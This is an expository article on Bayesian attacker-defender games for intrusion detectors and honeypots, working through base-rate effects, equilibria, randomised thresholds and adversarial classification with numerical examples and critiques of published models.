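# Bayesian attacker-defender games for AI-based intrusion detection and honeypots: assumptions and predictive record

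## Background: detectors, honeypots and games with hidden information

Bayesian attacker-defender games are mathematical models of computer security in which each side must act without knowing everything about the other. A network's defender cannot tell for certain which visitors are attackers, and an attacker cannot tell for certain which machines are real. Researchers specify what each side can do, what it knows and how much it values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Many of the models concern either intrusion detection systems, which raise alerts, or honeypots, which are decoys. Researchers use the equilibrium both as a rule for the defender to follow and as a forecast of what attackers will do. The rule may work well even if attackers behave nothing like the forecast.

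### Detectors and their errors

An intrusion detection system (a detector, for short) is software that monitors events on a network or a single machine and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. The simplest kind looks for signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of an email with an attachment called "freepics.exe". Signatures catch known threats very well but miss most new ones, and an attacker can evade the signature in this example by renaming the file "freepics2.exe".

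One kind of learned detector, described by Scarfone and Mell, observes a network for days or weeks and builds a profile of normal activity. The profile might record that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth in working hours. The detector then raises an alert when activity departs far from the profile. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also produces false alarms, because plenty of harmless activity is unusual. A large monthly file transfer will look like an anomaly if none occurred during the training period. If the detector keeps updating its profile, an attacker can also start with a little malicious activity and increase it so slowly that the profile comes to include it as normal. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists false alarms and contaminated profiles as the main weaknesses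 of this approach. Other learned detectors train on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary traffic, and how well they work depends on how closely future attacks resemble those examples.

Two rates summarise a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate events that do. Scarfone and Mell point out that reducing missed attacks usually means more false alarms, and that many organisations accept the trade. Neither rate gives the number an analyst most wants, which is the chance that a particular alert is a real attack. That depends also on the base rate *b*, the share of all events that are attacks:

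$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{b\cdot TPR}{b\cdot TPR+(1-b)\cdot FPR}$$

UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of connections are attacks and the detector classifies both attacks and legitimate connections with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 connections, 90 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 legitimate connections raise alerts, so about 92% of the alerts are false. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Even a 1% rate means thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes, according to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026).

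The formula, Bayes' rule, combines a prior belief (the base rate) with evidence (the alert) to give a posterior belief. Players in the games revise their beliefs in the same way.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy machine, service or login credential. Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003) defines it as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". It has no legitimate use, so almost any contact with it is suspect and the base-rate problem largely goes away. Spitzner gives the example of ten alerts a day instead of 10,000. But a honeypot only detects contact with itself, so it misses an intruder who goes straight to the real file server.

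Defenders use honeypots for detection, delay and intelligence, and these aims conflict. A decoy used for detection acts as an alarm inside the network. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots* explains that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls such decoys tripwires and keeps the word "honeypot" for systems that let analysts observe an attacker's techniques. Other decoys delay attackers. Spitzner mentions LaBrea Tarpit, one of a type of program that answers scans of unused addresses and then keeps the scanning tool waiting on a useless connection. Gathering intelligence takes longer because the attacker has to stay and work. One network of decoys captured encoded commands that intruders were sending over an obscure internet protocol.

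To deter attackers, a defender has to let them know that the network contains decoys without revealing which machines they are. Using decoys to gather intelligence requires secrecy instead. *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that in an NCSC pilot with 121 organisations, 90% preferred not to advertise their decoys. It also reports some evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company runs honeypots. A game's designer has to decide which of these aims the defender's payoffs represent, and the choice can change the equilibrium.

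Honeypots also differ in how much they let an attacker do. A low-interaction honeypot imitates a service or an operating system. For example, Honeyd, an open-source program by Niels Provos, monitors unused addresses and can imitate a Cisco router or a Windows web server. Such decoys take little work to run and are fairly safe, but they can respond only to actions the programmer foresaw, and Spitzner expected skilled attackers to recognize them eventually. A high-interaction honeypot is a real system running real software. It records far more but takes more work to run. An attacker who takes control of it may use it to attack other machines, so operators put a gateway in front of it to control outgoing traffic.

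*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats the difference as a spectrum and shows that honeypots are often poorly disguised. It cites Morishita and colleagues, who wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000 such honeypots on the internet. Since late 2022, developers have tried to make simple decoys convincing by having a large language model write the replies. Bridges and colleagues judged the gains in real deployments to be incremental. In the tests of *Honeyval* (2026), where the attackers were AI agents, these honeypots drew about 2.6 times as many web requests as rule-based ones.

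### A careless intruder or a careful one

Suppose a small company has a server full of customer records and an old test machine. Somebody has stolen a staff password and will use it tonight. The company's only security engineer has time to watch one machine closely. She knows that the intruder is either careless, using downloaded tools that work only on the test machine, or careful and able to break into both machines.

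Game theorists call "careless" and "careful" the intruder's *types*. A type is what a player knows about itself and the other player does not. Based on past incidents, the engineer thinks the intruder is careless with probability 70% and careful with probability 30%. This belief is the *prior*. *Payoffs* are the numbers assigned to each outcome. Suppose the engineer loses 10 if the intruder robs an unwatched server, 2 if the intruder takes over an unwatched test machine, and nothing if the intruder attacks the watched machine. The intruder gains 10 or 2 in the first two cases and loses 5 in the third, when it is caught. A *strategy* is a complete plan. The intruder's strategy gives an action for each type, including the one it turns out not to be, because the engineer has to consider both.

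Suppose the intruder attacks the test machine if careless and the server if careful. The engineer's expected loss is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 if they watch the server and 0.3 × 10 = 3 if they watch the test machine, so they should watch the server. But a careful intruder who expects this will switch to the test machine. The engineer would then do better to watch the test machine, which makes the server attractive again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. The engineer can instead use a *mixed strategy*, which picks among actions at random with set probabilities. They watch the server on some nights and the test machine on others, and the intruder cannot know which one the engineer is watching on a given night.

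What the engineer should do depends on what the intruder wants, but also on what the intruder thinks the engineer believes, on what the engineer thinks the intruder thinks, and so on without end. This regress held up the theory for years. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, got around it by imagining that chance holds a lottery before play begins and draws a type for every player. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the lottery. The players then know the rules of the game but not each other's types, and game theorists already had methods for that kind of uncertainty. Harsanyi also assumed that every player maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. Types can represent differences in ability as well. If the careless intruder cannot break into the server, the modeller can give that type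 an extremely low payoff for trying.

Two more papers followed in 1968. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* proved that the equilibria of the lottery game correspond exactly to equilibria of the original one. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* dealt with the lottery, calling a game consistent if all the players' beliefs could come from one shared distribution. Harsanyi recommended consistent models "in the absence of special reasons to the contrary", but also extended the theory to inconsistent ones. The work later earned him a share of the Nobel prize in economics.

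Special reasons seem to be common in network security. The engineer's 70% comes from the company's own incident records, which the intruder has probably never read. In an ordinary Bayesian model, however, the intruder knows the figure, knows that the engineer knows this, and so on.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no type of either player could raise its expected payoff by acting differently, given the other player's strategy and its own beliefs about that player's type.

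$$s_i^*(t_i)\in\arg\max_{a}\sum_{t_j}p(t_j\mid t_i)\;u_i\big(a,\,s_j^*(t_j);\,t_i,t_j\big)$$

Here *t* stands for a type, *p* for the probabilities of the lottery, *u* for a payoff and *s*\* for an equilibrium strategy. The subscripts *i* and *j* mark a player and its opponent.

Intrusions usually unfold in steps, and the defender learns along the way. Suppose that 90% of careless intruders scan the network noisily on arrival and only 10% of careful ones do. After a quiet evening the engineer should raise the probability of a careful intruder from 30% to about 79%. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires players to update like this after each move *m*, and to choose their best action at every point given the updated belief *μ*:

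$$\mu(t\mid m)=\frac{p(t)\,\sigma(m\mid t)}{\sum_{t'}p(t')\,\sigma(m\mid t')}$$

The term *σ*(*m*|*t*) is the probability that type *t* makes the move. It is also part of the equilibrium, because a careful intruder who expects the engineer to reason this way has a motive to make some noise. Models in which the defender sends misleading signals use the same logic with the roles reversed. When the equilibrium gives a move probability zero, the formula divides by zero and does not determine the belief. The modeller then has some freedom to choose the belief, and different choices can support quite different equilibria, so the model may not give a single forecast.

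In a *Stackelberg* game the defender moves first and commits to a strategy *x*, often a mixed one. The attacker observes *x*, though not tonight's random draw, and responds. The defender therefore picks the strategy whose consequences are best once each type of attacker has made its best reply, BR:

$$x^*\in\arg\max_{x}\sum_{t}p(t)\;U_D\big(x,\,BR_t(x);\,t\big)$$

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that security models often cast the defender as the leader, assuming that attackers will observe the defence and react to it. This seems fair for an intruder who spends weeks looking around, but less so for a program that tries the same stolen password on a million machines, since it observes very little.

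### Advice, forecast or guarantee

Pawlick and colleagues also remark that such models are useful only to the extent that they capture real features of the situation. Which features matter depends on how someone uses the equilibrium.

An equilibrium can serve as advice to the defender. Harsanyi's Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information* (1995), describes game theory as a theory of rational behaviour, and such a theory naturally produces advice. The advice can be tested by comparing the defender's losses under the equilibrium strategy and under an alternative, against the same attackers. The alternative should be one a competent defender might really use, and the attackers should make their own choices, whether or not these match the equilibrium.

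A forecast is more demanding, because it is a claim about the attackers themselves. To test it, researchers have to record what attackers choose and compare the frequencies with those the model predicted, preferably with the prediction fixed beforehand. They also have to compare it with rival forecasts. For example, attackers may simply repeat last month's behaviour, or they may follow quantal response, choosing better options more often but not always. If a rival forecast fits as well, the data are little evidence for the equilibrium. A simulated attacker programmed to play the best reply provides no evidence for the forecast.

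Some advice is good only if the equilibrium forecast is wrong. Harsanyi's 1968 work already covered how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. If the company's records showed that careful intruders always attack the server out of habit, the engineer should watch the server every night, even though no equilibrium of that game includes this strategy.

The remaining use is to guarantee a worst-case bound on the defender's expected loss, whatever the attacker does. An engineer who tosses a fair coin each night expects to lose at most 5, because an attack on the server succeeds half the time and the loss is then 10. The bound holds for both types and needs no prior. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best such bound, although in a game with types that bound is an average over the prior. With other payoffs, an equilibrium may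 give no useful guarantee. Average results against ordinary attackers provide little evidence that a bound holds; the relevant test is a determined search for an attack that breaks it. The company's bound fails if the intruder finds a third machine that the engineer left out of the model.

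## Theory: the game between an attacker and a learned detector

Running a detector uses time and power, and on small devices this largely determines how to use it. In a wireless ad hoc network, devices pass messages for one another without central equipment, and each has to judge for itself whether a neighbour is attacking it. Liu, Comaniciu and Man (2006), in *A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks*, modelled each pair of neighbours as a Bayesian game in which the defender does not know whether the other device is malicious. They analysed a static version and a dynamic one, in which the defender updates its belief as the game goes on. They proposed using a lightweight monitor to estimate what the neighbour is doing, and a heavyweight monitor, which uses much more energy, as a last resort.

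A simplified game with invented numbers shows why the defender's belief matters. Suppose the defender loses 50 points if an attack succeeds and 1 point for running the heavyweight monitor, which always stops an attack and makes the attacker lose points. If fewer than 2% of neighbours are malicious, running the monitor loses the defender more points than it saves on average, even if every malicious neighbour attacks. The defender therefore leaves it off, and the malicious neighbours attack freely. Above 2%, both sides randomise. Malicious neighbours attack just often enough that 2% of encounters are attacks, which makes the defender indifferent between running the monitor and leaving it off. The attack rate stays at 2% whether 5% or 50% of neighbours are malicious, because each one attacks less often when there are more of them.

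In a dynamic game, the defender might start by believing that a neighbour is malicious with probability 1%. If the lightweight monitor then records behaviour that is ten times as likely from a malicious device as from a normal one, the probability rises to about 9% and the heavyweight monitor becomes worth using. A malicious neighbour can try to avoid this by making the same requests as normal users. In an example from *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018), attackers and legitimate users can both ask for extra privileges on a system, and the defender has to respond without knowing which kind of user is asking. The paper proves that a static game of this sort has at least one Bayesian Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, as long as the number of types is finite.

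### Sophisticated and naive attackers

*Strategic Deployment of Honeypots in Blockchain-based IoT Systems* (Commey, Hounsinou and Crosby, 2024) combines a learned detector with honeypots in a network of smart devices, such as health monitors, that coordinate through a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers). When the detector finds suspicious traffic at a device, a program stored on the blockchain isolates the device and redirects the traffic to a honeypot server. Analysts can then study the attacker's methods, and the device returns to normal work once it is safe.

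The game begins with a random draw of the attacker's type, sophisticated (S) or naive (N). The attacker then chooses whether to attack, and the defender chooses whether to deploy a honeypot without knowing the attacker's type or choice. Deploying a honeypot lowers the defender's payoff by $C_h$. If an attacker of type *t* hits the honeypot, the defender gains $B_{d,t}$ and the attacker loses $C_{d,t}$. If there is no honeypot, the attack succeeds, and the defender loses $C_{a,t}$ while the attacker gains $B_{a,t}$.

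Commey and colleagues set the honeypot cost at 2, the detection benefits at 10 (sophisticated) and 8 (naive), and the losses from successful attacks at 50 (sophisticated) and 30 (naive). They assume 40% of attackers are sophisticated. They give no numbers for the attackers' payoffs, so this section uses illustrative ones. A sophisticated attacker gains 40 from success and loses 20 if caught, while a naive one gains 20 from success and loses 20 if caught. The last two columns of the table list the payoffs for each type, with the defender's first.

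| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, attack | $B_{d,t}-C_h$ | $-C_{d,t}$ | 8, −20 | 6, −20 |
| Honeypot, no attack | $-C_h$ | 0 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| No honeypot, attack | $-C_{a,t}$ | $B_{a,t}$ | −50, 40 | −30, 20 |
| No honeypot, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, the defender has to randomise between deploying a honeypot and not deploying one. The paper instead describes a pure equilibrium in which the defender always deploys, provided that the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the honeypot. At the attack rates in its simulations (50% for sophisticated attackers and 90% for naive ones), the benefit is about 32.5 and the cost is 2, so deploying is the defender's best reply if those rates are fixed. But an attacker who is certain to meet a honeypot can only lose by attacking, so both types abstain,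 and the defender then incurs the cost of 2 for no benefit. Never deploying isn't an equilibrium either, because then both types attack.

Let *β* be the probability of deployment. An attacker of type *t* expects $(1-\beta)B_{a,t}-\beta C_{d,t}$ from attacking and 0 from abstaining, so it is indifferent when

$$\beta_t=\frac{B_{a,t}}{B_{a,t}+C_{d,t}}$$

For the mixed equilibrium, Commey and colleagues require both types to be indifferent at the same *β*. This is usually impossible because the two types have different thresholds. With the illustrative payoffs, the sophisticated type is indifferent at 40/60, or 2/3, and the naive type at 20/40, or 1/2. Both conditions can hold only if the two types have the same ratio of gain to loss.

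To find the actual equilibrium, consider each possible value of *β*. Below 2/3, every sophisticated attacker attacks, which makes deployment worthwhile every time, so *β* should be 1. Above 2/3, nobody attacks and *β* should be 0. Only 2/3 is left. Naive attackers abstain at that rate, since attacking would cost them 6.7 on average. Sophisticated attackers are indifferent, and they must attack with a probability $\alpha_S$ that makes the defender indifferent too:

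$$\alpha_S=\frac{C_h}{p_S\,(B_{d,S}+C_{a,S})}=\frac{2}{0.4\times 60}=\frac{1}{12}$$

In equilibrium, the defender deploys two-thirds of the time, sophisticated attackers attack about 8.3% of the time, and naive attackers never attack. If the naive type had the higher threshold, it would be the only one to attack, about 8.8% of the time. This could easily happen, because a naive attacker who runs a free tool from a rented machine may lose very little when caught. With a loss of 5 instead of 20, its threshold would be 0.8. Skill affects the threshold only through the ratio of gain to loss.

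The exception is when sophisticated attackers make up less than 1 in 30 of the total, because their attacks alone would not justify a honeypot. Sophisticated attackers would then attack every time, the deployment rate would drop to 1/2, and naive attackers would attack just often enough for the two groups' attacks together to justify a honeypot.

In this equilibrium, the deployment rate depends only on the attackers' payoffs, and the attack rate depends only on the defender's payoffs and the prior. Oddly, if honeypots became twice as expensive, the defender would still deploy them two-thirds of the time, but sophisticated attackers would attack twice as often. This is typical of mixed equilibria, because each side's probabilities keep the other side indifferent between its options. Researchers could test this prediction by changing the cost of a honeypot and counting attacks.

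### Why the equilibrium is poor advice here

The defender loses an average of 1.67 per encounter in equilibrium, but this figure can change if the attackers depart from their equilibrium strategies. The next table gives the defender's payoff at four deployment rates under three assumptions about the attackers. In the first results column, the attackers know the rate and choose their best reply. In the second, they attack at the fixed rates from the paper's simulations, and in the third, they do whatever hurts the defender most.

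| Deployment rate | Best reply | Fixed rates (50% and 90%) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −38 | −26.2 | −38 |
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | −1.3 if S abstains, −5.3 if S attacks | −5.9 | −8.1 |
| 5/6 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Always | −2 | 4.3 | −2 |

Deploying five times in six looks clearly better than the equilibrium rate. At 5/6, the benefit from catching a sophisticated attacker offsets the loss from missing one, and naive attacks leave the defender better off on average. The defender's expected loss therefore never exceeds the cost of the honeypots, 1.67. This equals the equilibrium loss, but the defender can guarantee it without knowing the attackers' payoffs or trusting them to be rational. At the equilibrium rate, the worst-case loss is 8.1.

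A defender who could convince attackers that the rate is 70% would do slightly better still, losing 1.4, because both types would stay away. But this depends on knowing the attackers' payoffs. If success is worth 50 to a sophisticated attacker rather than 40, its threshold rises to about 71%, so it attacks every time and the defender loses 4.6. Deploying slightly too seldom therefore increases the defender's loss much more than deploying slightly too often.

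### What an alert adds

The analysis so far leaves out the detector. Commey and colleagues assume it catches 60% of sophisticated attacks and 90% of naive ones, with a false positive rate of 5%. They also set a penalty $P_n$ of 1 for treating a normal user as an attacker. Neither the error rates nor the penalty appears in the payoff table, which doesn't include normal users.

Suppose 1% of visits are attacks. This figure is also illustrative, since the paper does not give one. Out of 10,000 visits, 40 are sophisticated attacks and 60 are naive ones. The detector raises an alert for 24 of the sophisticated attacks, 54 of the naive ones, and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate visits.

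$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{24+54}{24+54+495}\approx 14\%$$

About six in seven alerts are false. Sophisticated attackers account for 40% of all attacks, 31% of attacks that raise an alert, and 73% of attacks that do not.

Is it still worth deploying a honeypot after an alert? Let *q* be the posterior probability of an attack and *V* the difference that a honeypot makes when there is one, which is the detection benefit plus the loss avoided. *V* is 60 for a sophisticated attack, 38 for a naive one, and about 44.8 for the mixture that raises alerts. The defender pays for the honeypot in any case, and pays the penalty too if the visitor is legitimate. Deployment pays when

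$$qV>C_h+(1-q)P_n\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{C_h+P_n}{V+P_n}$$

After an alert, a honeypot is justified if the probability of an attack is above 3/45.8, or 6.6%, and the posterior is 14%. Without an alert, the probability is only 0.23%, so the defender should do nothing. A detector whose alerts are mostly wrong can therefore still be useful if acting on an alert costs much less than missing an attack. But if attacks made up less than about 0.45% of visits, even an alert would not justify a honeypot at these costs.

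The 1% attack rate can change, however, because attackers decide whether to attack. Suppose the 10,000 visits include 100 potential attackers, with the same illustrative payoffs as before, and the defender deploys a honeypot only after an alert, and after every alert. A naive attacker would then meet a honeypot 90% of the time and stay away. A sophisticated attacker would meet one 60% of the time, which is below its threshold of 2/3, so it would attack. Without the naive attackers, only 24 of 519 alerts would be real, or 4.6%. That is just under the 4.9% needed to justify a honeypot against sophisticated attackers, so the defender would rather ignore the alerts, which would bring the naive attackers back.

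In the equilibrium of this extended game, the defender deploys after five in nine alerts, naive attackers attack about 5% of the time, and sophisticated ones attack every time. The defender cannot deter the sophisticated attackers by responding to alerts, because the detector misses too many of them. Deploying without an alert could deter them, but with so many legitimate visitors the defender would lose more than it gained. The presence of legitimate visitors therefore protects sophisticated attackers. In the original game, where every visitor was a potential attacker, they attacked only one time in twelve.

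### Choosing an attack just below the threshold

The sophisticated attackers above have a fixed 40% chance of escaping the detector, but real attackers can work to improve their chances. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, use the example of an attacker who guesses passwords to get into a server. Guessing faster makes the attack succeed sooner but also makes it more noticeable. The defender decides how many login attempts per second should trigger an inspection. A low threshold catches slow attacks but also flags many legitimate users who have forgotten their passwords.

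Defenders usually choose the single threshold that minimises the expected loss from errors. This works against attackers who never adapt, but an attacker who knows the threshold, perhaps from running a copy of the same detector, will attack at the highest intensity that does not trigger an alert.

Varying the threshold at random can lead the attacker to choose a less intense attack. For example, suppose an undetected attack of intensity *x* earns the attacker *x*, and a detected attack loses it 2. Against a fixed threshold of 8, the attacker chooses 8. Suppose the defender then lowers the threshold to 5 on a fraction *f* of days, chosen at random. An attack at 8 now earns $8(1-f)-2f=8-10f$ on average, while an attack at 5 is never detected and always earns 5. Once *f* exceeds 30%, the attacker does better to attack at 5 every day, including the days when an attack at 8 would have gone undetected.

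Lisý and colleagues computed equilibria for a real intrusion detection system using its measured ROC curves, which show the true positive rate at each false positive rate as the detection threshold varies. In their model, half the attackers are rational and the other half attack in the same way whatever the defender does. Across 34 curves, randomising the threshold reduced the defender's expected cost compared with the best fixed threshold, by 15% on average in the Stackelberg version of the game and by 9% in the Nash equilibrium. Randomising between only two thresholds produces most of the effect, although the exact optimum needs infinitely many in some versions of the game.

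These savings were calculated using a real detector and a mathematical model of rational attackers. The strategies can also be hard to put into practice. For the password-guessing detector, the solution uses a threshold with a false positive rate of nearly 80% for 13.5% of the time. The model assigns the same loss to each false alarm, however many there are, but a security team can inspect only a limited number per day.

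Engineers routinely replace a threshold with a random mixture of two others when the mixture performs better at the same average false positive rate. Lisý and colleagues point out that this is safe only if attackers do not react. A rational attacker facing the mixture will aim at one of its two thresholds, and the damage may be quite different from the damage at the original threshold.

### Letting the defender use any classifier

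A single threshold simplifies a detector that may use dozens of features. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender use any classifier, meaning any rule that labels each possible pattern of behaviour as an attack or as normal. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of patterns. Normal users produce patterns according to a fixed distribution $P_N$, and a visitor is an attacker with probability *p*. The attacker chooses a pattern *v* that earns a reward *R*(*v*), and loses $c_d$ if the defender flags it. The defender loses $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm.

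They prove that the defender loses nothing by using only rules of the form "flag everything that would earn an attacker at least this much", with the cutoff chosen at random. The boundary between the two classes depends on what the attacker wants, rather than on how the training data look, as in ordinary machine learning.

The attacker's indifference determines how often the defender should use each cutoff. Suppose the possible rewards, in increasing order, are $r_1, r_2$ and so on. An attacker who is willing to choose either of two neighbouring rewards must expect the same from both, so the probability of detection has to rise by exactly enough to cancel the extra reward:

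$$\pi(r_i)-\pi(r_{i-1})=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

Similarly, the defender must be indifferent about flagging any pattern that it flags only some of the time. Flagging it recovers $c_d$ from an attacker and costs $c_{fa}$ for a normal user, which gives the attacker's probability of choosing the pattern:

$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P_N(v)$$

The attacker imitates normal users, but only those whose behaviour is most rewarding for an attacker. In one of the paper's examples, normal users access a server an average of 20 times out of a possible 100, and 20% of visitors are attackers. Under the formula, the attacker uses each of its patterns 4.7 times as often as normal users do. Since the attacker's probabilities must add up to 1, it imitates roughly the busiest fifth of users, with 23 or more accesses.

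This is a precise forecast about attackers, and researchers could check it against records of real intrusions. The same example looks strange as advice, because the detection probability rises by only 1/120 with each access above 23, so a visitor who accesses the server all 100 times still escapes 36% of the time. A normal user would practically never do this, and any sensible administrator would flag it. Dritsoula and colleagues call this result somewhat counter-intuitive. It arises because the equilibrium attacker almost never chooses such an extreme pattern, so the defender gains almost nothing by always flagging it. Against a clumsy attacker, always flagging it would help a great deal and cause almost no false alarms.

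Unlike the honeypot game, this game guarantees the defender a limit on its expected loss. Apart from false alarms, whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, and the attacker cannot influence the defender's losses from false alarms. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the defender's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case expected loss. Dritsoula and colleagues use this to answer doubts about whether attackers are rational, since the limit holds even if they are not. As evidence that people randomise, they cite studies of athletes, who seem to mix their plays as the theory predicts. But athletes face the same situation many times and learn how often opponents make each choice, whereas many intruders get far less practice against any one defender.

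The guarantee depends on the assumed payoffs. In the model, the attacker keeps its reward even when the defender flags the attack. This assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that earned money before the store removed it, but not for a spam email that a filter blocks before anyone reads it, as the paper acknowledges.

They also calculated how much a new source of data would help the defender. At first the defender measures only how often a visitor accesses a valuable server, then also measures how many of the visitor's connections to other machines fail, which tends to be a sign of scanning. The defender gains while the attacker is unaware of the new measurement and loses much of that gain once the attacker adapts. Some of the gain remains even when both sides know everything. An evaluation that uses attacks recorded before the change would measure only the gain before the attacker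 adapts, and so would overstate the new feature's value.

### Several types of attacker

Dritsoula and colleagues model one type of strategic attacker. In an earlier version, *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), the defender has to tell a strategic spy from a naive spammer, who makes no strategic choices. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the theory to any number of strategic types with different aims, and lets the gain from an undetected attack and the loss from a detected one vary freely with the attacker's type and the pattern it chooses.

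Let $B_t(v)$ be the gain and $C_t(v)$ the loss for type *t*. The defender chooses one number for each type, $G_t$, which is the most that type may expect to gain. It then flags each pattern just often enough to enforce all of these limits:

$$\pi(v)=\max\left\{0,\ \max_t\frac{B_t(v)-G_t}{B_t(v)+C_t(v)}\right\}$$

If there is only one possible attack and the limits are zero, the formula reduces to the higher of the two thresholds in the honeypot game, which is 2/3 with the illustrative payoffs. For each pattern, the attacker type that is hardest to deter sets the detection rate. The other types are then deterred more than necessary, so it is a mistake to require every type to be indifferent.

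With this formula, the defender has to find only a few numbers, no matter how many patterns there are. Roussillon and Loiseau show how to estimate these numbers from labelled examples without knowing the distribution of normal behaviour or the share of attacks in advance. The defender still has to know what each pattern would be worth to each type of attacker.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 credit card transactions from 2013, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. A fraudster gains the transaction amount *A* if the bank lets it through. The bank should therefore block transactions above a threshold *G* with probability $1-G/A$, so that a fraudster expects to gain *G* from any amount above it. When false alarms are cheap, the bank blocks about 90% of €700 transactions, which limits the fraudster's expected gain to roughly €70. When false alarms cost about twelve times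 as much, it blocks about 10% and the limit is roughly €630. Roussillon and Loiseau kept the real legitimate transactions but replaced the recorded frauds with attackers assumed to adapt perfectly, so the example provides no evidence about how fraudsters choose amounts.

Other researchers have included uncertainty about the attacker's aims in regression models, which predict a number, such as a price or a risk score, instead of a label. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) models a learner whose data can be manipulated by an adversary with partly conflicting interests. The learner has only a prior over what the adversary wants. The paper gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. If there were several, the learner might prepare for one while the adversary plays another. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian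 Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games. Neither paper is about intrusion detection, but a detector that gives each event a suspicion score faces a similar problem.

A detector usually combines two tasks, learning what attackers prefer and deciding what to act on. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), which does consider intrusion detection, separates them and makes the decisions partly at random, within operational limits. A defender could then add a limit on inspections per day without retraining the model of attacker preferences.

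### What the models assume

All the security games above assume that the defender knows what attackers want. Commey and colleagues list as a limitation that their players are rational and have complete information about the game's parameters. Adding types relaxes this assumption only a little. In Roussillon and Loiseau's model, the defender does not know which type it faces, but it knows exactly what each type would gain or lose from every pattern. Nobody publishes such figures for intruders. A company can estimate its own losses from a stolen database much better than it can estimate what the thief will get for it. This is a reason to prefer strategies like the 5/6 rule, which use only the defender's own payoffs.

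The models also assume a common prior. This assumption matters little in the simple honeypot game, where the deployment rate stays at 2/3 for any share of sophisticated attackers above 1 in 30. It matters more once there is a detector, because whether to act on an alert depends on how common attacks are, and a defender who wrongly believes the share of attacks is below 0.45% will ignore every alert. Attackers must also know how normal users behave in order to imitate the busiest fifth of them. Roussillon and Loiseau consider this reasonable on social media, where messages are public, but an outsider who has just broken into a company's internal network has no such record to study.

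The 14% calculation also assumes that error rates stay constant for each type of attacker. The classification games improve on this by letting the attacker choose its behaviour, so the game determines the true positive rate, but they still assume that normal users' behaviour never changes. In practice, a new application or a switch to working from home can change the false positive rate overnight. Lisý and colleagues take both rates from measured curves, so any flaws in the data used to measure a detector carry over into the equilibrium.

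Finally, the games have one defender and one attacker, who usually meet once. Lisý and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender will face many attackers, but represent them as a single player by assuming they all have the same costs and penalties. An attack probability of 1/12 could then mean that each sophisticated attacker attacks one time in twelve, or that one in twelve always attacks and the others never do. The total count would look the same in both cases, but the records of individual attackers would look very different. Real attackers can also share what they learn. If one discovers that the detector is using its strict threshold today and tells the rest, the randomness no longer protects the defender until the threshold changes. The defender may also be a team that has to divide its time between several simultaneous attacks, so that a noisy attack on one machine draws attention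 away from a quiet one elsewhere.

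## Theory: honeypots as signals that shape what attackers believe

In the honeypot game of Commey and colleagues, attackers decide whether to attack before learning anything about the machine. In practice, intruders usually first check which services a machine offers, how busy it is and what files it holds, all of which a defender can arrange in advance. Signalling games treat the machine's appearance as a message from the defender, who knows whether the machine is a honeypot, to the attacker, who has to guess.

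### What an attacker can learn from a machine's appearance

*A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) sets out the basic version. Each machine is randomly made real or a honeypot, with probabilities that both sides know. The defender then chooses how the machine looks, so either kind can pose as the other. The attacker sees the machine's appearance, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and decides whether to attack. It can also test the machine first, which lowers its payoff. The attacker wants to hit real machines and avoid honeypots, while the defender wants the opposite because an attack on a honeypot reveals the attacker's methods.

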